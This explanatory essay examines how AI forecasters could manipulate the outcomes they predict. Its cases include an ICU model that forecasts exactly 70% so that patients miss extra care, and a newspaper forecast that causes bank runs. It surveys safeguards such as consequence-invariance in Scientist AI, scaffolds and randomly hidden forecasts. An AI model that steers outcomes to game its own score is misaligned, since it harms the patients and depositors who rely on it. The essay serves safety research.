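Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence without any gradient through the outcome:

1. The model searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, because developers designed it to or because it learned to.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
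3. A model trained only on historical data generalises to questions whose outcomes it can influence.
4. Developers build powerful models by a method that does not rely on gradients.

The lack of a direct term rewarding influence does not block any of these routes. Krueger and colleagues' copying experiments are direct evidence for the second route, while the first and third depend on what a trained model has learned.

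The same paper illustrates the danger with an example in which an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster that optimised its score would predict exactly 70% for these patients, because that forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.13, lower than any other. They would then get no extra care, and 90% of them would die.

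Under supervised retraining, the forecast would instead keep crossing the threshold, because every forecast up to 70% is too low and every higher one is too high. If each update is small, the upward and downward corrections balance when about 70% of the patients die. Leaving out the influence term therefore saves about 20 patients in every 100, but giving all 100 extra care would save another 50.

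Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters for the risk both with and without the extra care, and scoring each by how much it beats the others. If one forecaster steers the hospital towards a more predictable choice, the others also predict more accurately, so it gains nothing. The main theorem assumes every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

The third route is the hardest to rule out, because historical questions give no evidence about how a model will treat its own influence. A very capable model could also work out that self-fulfilling prophecies exist, even if its training data contained none. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, gives one reason for optimism. A model that maximises its expected score must first estimate the probabilities and then work out what to report. On historical data the second step doesn't improve the score, so training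 may favour the simpler approach of reporting the estimate, though Hudson and Treutlein don't treat this as a guarantee.

### Consequence-invariance

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to close more of these routes with a design called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true given a fixed dataset. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

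The main safeguard is consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what follows from deploying its answers. This covers the loss, the update rule and the choice among checkpoints (saved versions of the model). It applies both to consequences that have happened and to those that developers only predict or want.

For the newspaper's AI, this would rule out much more than the influence term:

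- Developers could not keep whichever version had the lowest Brier loss on live forecasts, even if gradient descent had trained every version. They would have to compare versions on the fixed dataset.
- They could not reward forecasts according to live scores, as policy-gradient methods can.
- They could not train the AI against simulated depositors in a way that rewarded it for their reactions.
- They could not penalise it for each bank run, although fewer runs would be a good result.

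The Predictor must still be able to forecast its own effects. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a published forecast as an intervention, an event that someone brings about from outside. The Predictor can then estimate f(0.3), the probability of a run if the newspaper prints 0.3. If training simulates what happens after the newspaper prints a number, no training signal must pass back through that number.

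One construction that they consider sufficient puts a stop-gradient in a different place from the one described earlier. It keeps the loss on questions about the future from changing the Predictor's explanations of the past, so the dataset alone shapes those explanations. Otherwise, training might push the Predictor toward an account of the past because of what that account implied for later events.

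A surrounding program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It searches for a fixed point of the estimated response function, which is a number the Predictor would still output after taking its publication into account. If there are several, it chooses by explicit, auditable criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, it could choose 0.1 over 0.9, which ordinary retraining cannot do once it has settled at 0.9. If no fixed point exists, it can publish the number that comes closest to being one. It also withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too much.

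This design still involves choosing between outcomes, but it moves that choice from the model's weights into a program that people can inspect.

### The symmetry test and the safety bound

The ban covers explicit signals, but training might still favour certain consequences in less obvious ways, so Bengio and colleagues add a formal test. It uses shuffles, which relabel possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. Training passes if applying the same shuffle to both the pre-update and post-update models leaves the probability of the update unchanged.

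In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and any forecast that gives a move right a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true. (The printed formula has its inequality reversed, which would make the forecasts self-defeating.) A forecaster could therefore steer the number without being inaccurate. Swapping left and right is a valid shuffle here, so a Predictor that is unaffected by shuffles and leans right at −3 must lean left equally at +3. It cannot pull the number towards +5 from both −3 and +3, which would require leaning right at both. It could still pull the number towards 0, as the paper acknowledges.

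The corresponding swap does not protect the bank's depositors. It would exchange runs with quiet months, and each forecast p with 1 − p, which would move the fixed point at 0.6 to 0.4. The swap is not a valid shuffle because it changes the probabilities.

The paper then bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with the safeguard on publication. It groups Predictors into bands with similar losses. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. An appendix gives a more detailed bound for each band:

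exp(K + M + log N − dΨ)

dΨ measures how rare dangerous Predictors are, and N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. M corrects for a starting distribution that favours some Predictors, and K measures how far training could concentrate on the dangerous ones.

Consequence-invariance is meant to keep K small. Training that gets no signal about consequences could favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something else the training uses, such as the size of the gradients. Bengio and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that this correlation is weak, and they suggest how to test for it.

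The rarity term relies on harms that need many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a safety monitor for a chatbot has to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000, though the theorem doesn't assume independence. A harmful self-fulfilling forecast doesn't need coordinated errors. The newspaper only has to print one number, 0.9, which is accurate once depositors have read it. Protection against such a forecast has to come from the scaffold.

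### A loop made of separate training runs

Within one training run, the dataset never includes the outcomes of the Predictor's own forecasts. But Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add outcomes observed after deployment to a larger dataset for a later run. Their introduction describes training with no feedback loop in which the model's deployed outputs generate training gradients. Each training run fits that description, but a series of them may not. If the first Predictor's forecasts cause bank runs and the second Predictor is trained on those outcomes, the series is a slow form of the retraining described earlier, and it could settle at 0.9 even though no Predictor was trained on the outcomes of its own forecasts.

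Recording each forecast as an intervention is a partial answer. Without that record, retraining attributes every bank run to the bank's condition. If the dataset includes the number the newspaper printed, the second Predictor can attribute some of the runs to the forecast and estimate what a different forecast would have caused. The scaffold could then find the fixed point at 0.1 even though the newspaper had always printed 0.9.

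That estimate is only as good as the evidence behind it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* showed that records usually cannot separate a forecast's effect from the effect of the features that produced it, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this an important obstacle in practice. For the earlier bank, whose risk is u = 0.4 if nobody reads the forecast q, the three formulas that fitted the old records equally well recommend very different forecasts:

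| Formula for the risk | Self-confirming forecast | True risk if the newspaper prints it |
|---|---|---|
| u + 0.5q (correct) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5u | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.5q | 0 | 0.4 |

The third formula attributes all of the risk to the forecast, so a scaffold designed to prevent runs would, using that formula, print 0 and predict no runs. The true risk would be 0.4. An ideal Predictor would remain uncertain about which formula was correct, and a cautious scaffold might then withhold the forecast, but more records of the same kind would never resolve that uncertainty.

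A series of runs can supply some of the missing evidence. If the second version prints 0.6 for the same bank, the formulas predict risks of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, so the outcomes at many such banks would show which formula is right. This works only if depositors react the same way in both periods. If they had become more nervous for some other reason, the Predictor might attribute the resulting change in risk to the forecast. The evidence also stops accumulating once the forecasts settle.

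Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating simple situations where a forecast affects an outcome and adding the results to the dataset as further evidence. These could teach a Predictor that forecasts have effects, but not how strongly a particular bank's depositors react to one. The paper sets out requirements and leaves the design of a working system to later research, so nobody has yet tested how well what a Predictor learns from these simple situations applies to others.

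Selection can also happen between runs. If a company abandons forecasters with poor live scores and builds on those with good ones, it favours influence just as an outer loop would. To prevent this, developers would have to apply the ban on selection to decisions about which projects to continue, as well as to each run.

### Training on forecasts that nobody read

In an older remedy, which Rubi and Johannes credit to Stuart Armstrong, the system hides a small, randomly chosen share of forecasts until the events resolve, and developers train the model only on those. Because these forecasts were hidden, they cannot have affected their own labels.

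This differs from training on historical questions because the model makes each forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it. For the same bank, the three rules that a model might have learned would get these average supervised gradients (a positive gradient lowers the forecast):

| Rule the model has learned | Forecast for a current question | Historical questions | Randomly hidden forecasts | Published forecasts |
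|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore readers | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Match the risk it will produce | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Seek the lowest expected loss | 1 | 0 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

On historical questions, all three rules still give 0.4. Only random hiding corrects both of the rules that take readers into account.

Random hiding favours a forecast of 0.4, which is wrong once people read it. It also discards most of the data. A newspaper that covered 1,000 similar banks and hid 5% of its forecasts would get 50 usable outcomes a month, which would make the standard error of the observed run rate about 4.5 times as large as with all 1,000.

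Hiding a forecast can also fail to keep influence out of the training data. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who want an answer will ask the same question again in other words, and may then see a forecast much like the hidden one. A second forecaster causes a similar problem. Suppose two newspapers each train only on months when they hid their own forecast but depositors could still read the other's. If both forecasts start at 0.65, each newspaper learns from bank runs that the other's forecast helped cause, and both forecasts end at 0.9, as if neither newspaper had hidden anything. They could avoid this by hiding their forecasts in the same months.

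Developers may not need to discard all the published outcomes. Suppose a run at the original bank has a probability of 0.1 when nobody reads a forecast. If the developers refit on all months, 4% of them unread, the fixed points at 0.6 and 0.9 disappear. A forecast that starts at 0.9 falls to within 0.01 of 0.1, but this takes 46 monthly refits. This small share of unread months is enough only because, when the forecast is between 0.6 and 0.9, the true probability exceeds it by at most about 0.02. A stronger pull towards 0.9 would require more unread months.

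In medicine, hiding forecasts can harm patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so a model refitted on everyone's outcomes would underestimate the risk. The paper proposes training the next model on the outcomes of a holdout set, made up of randomly chosen women who get the usual care without a score. A larger holdout set exposes more women to a higher risk of pre-eclampsia, but a smaller one makes the next score less accurate for everyone else.

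Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost of this approach can grow as slowly as the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large would have only four times the cost. They argue that refusing to use a holdout set is often the less ethical choice, because the resulting errors in the score affect every patient.

Doctors may prefer a forecast trained on cases where no one saw the forecast to a self-confirming one. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. Retraining might settle at 30%, which is accurate given the treatment it prompts, but that treatment is milder than a score of 50% would prompt. Doctors deciding how to treat the patient need to know the untreated risk. The self-confirming forecast is more useful to an investor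 or a depositor, who usually wants to know what will actually happen.

Withholding forecasts at random could also supply the evidence that a series of Scientist AI runs might lack. For the bank with u = 0.4, the three formulas predict risks of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 when nobody sees a forecast. About 50 withheld forecasts for such banks would give a standard error of roughly 0.07, small enough to tell the formulas apart. The scaffold already withholds some forecasts when it predicts that publishing them would cause harm, but those cases may differ from the rest. Developers would have to withhold others at random, including some that readers would have found useful.
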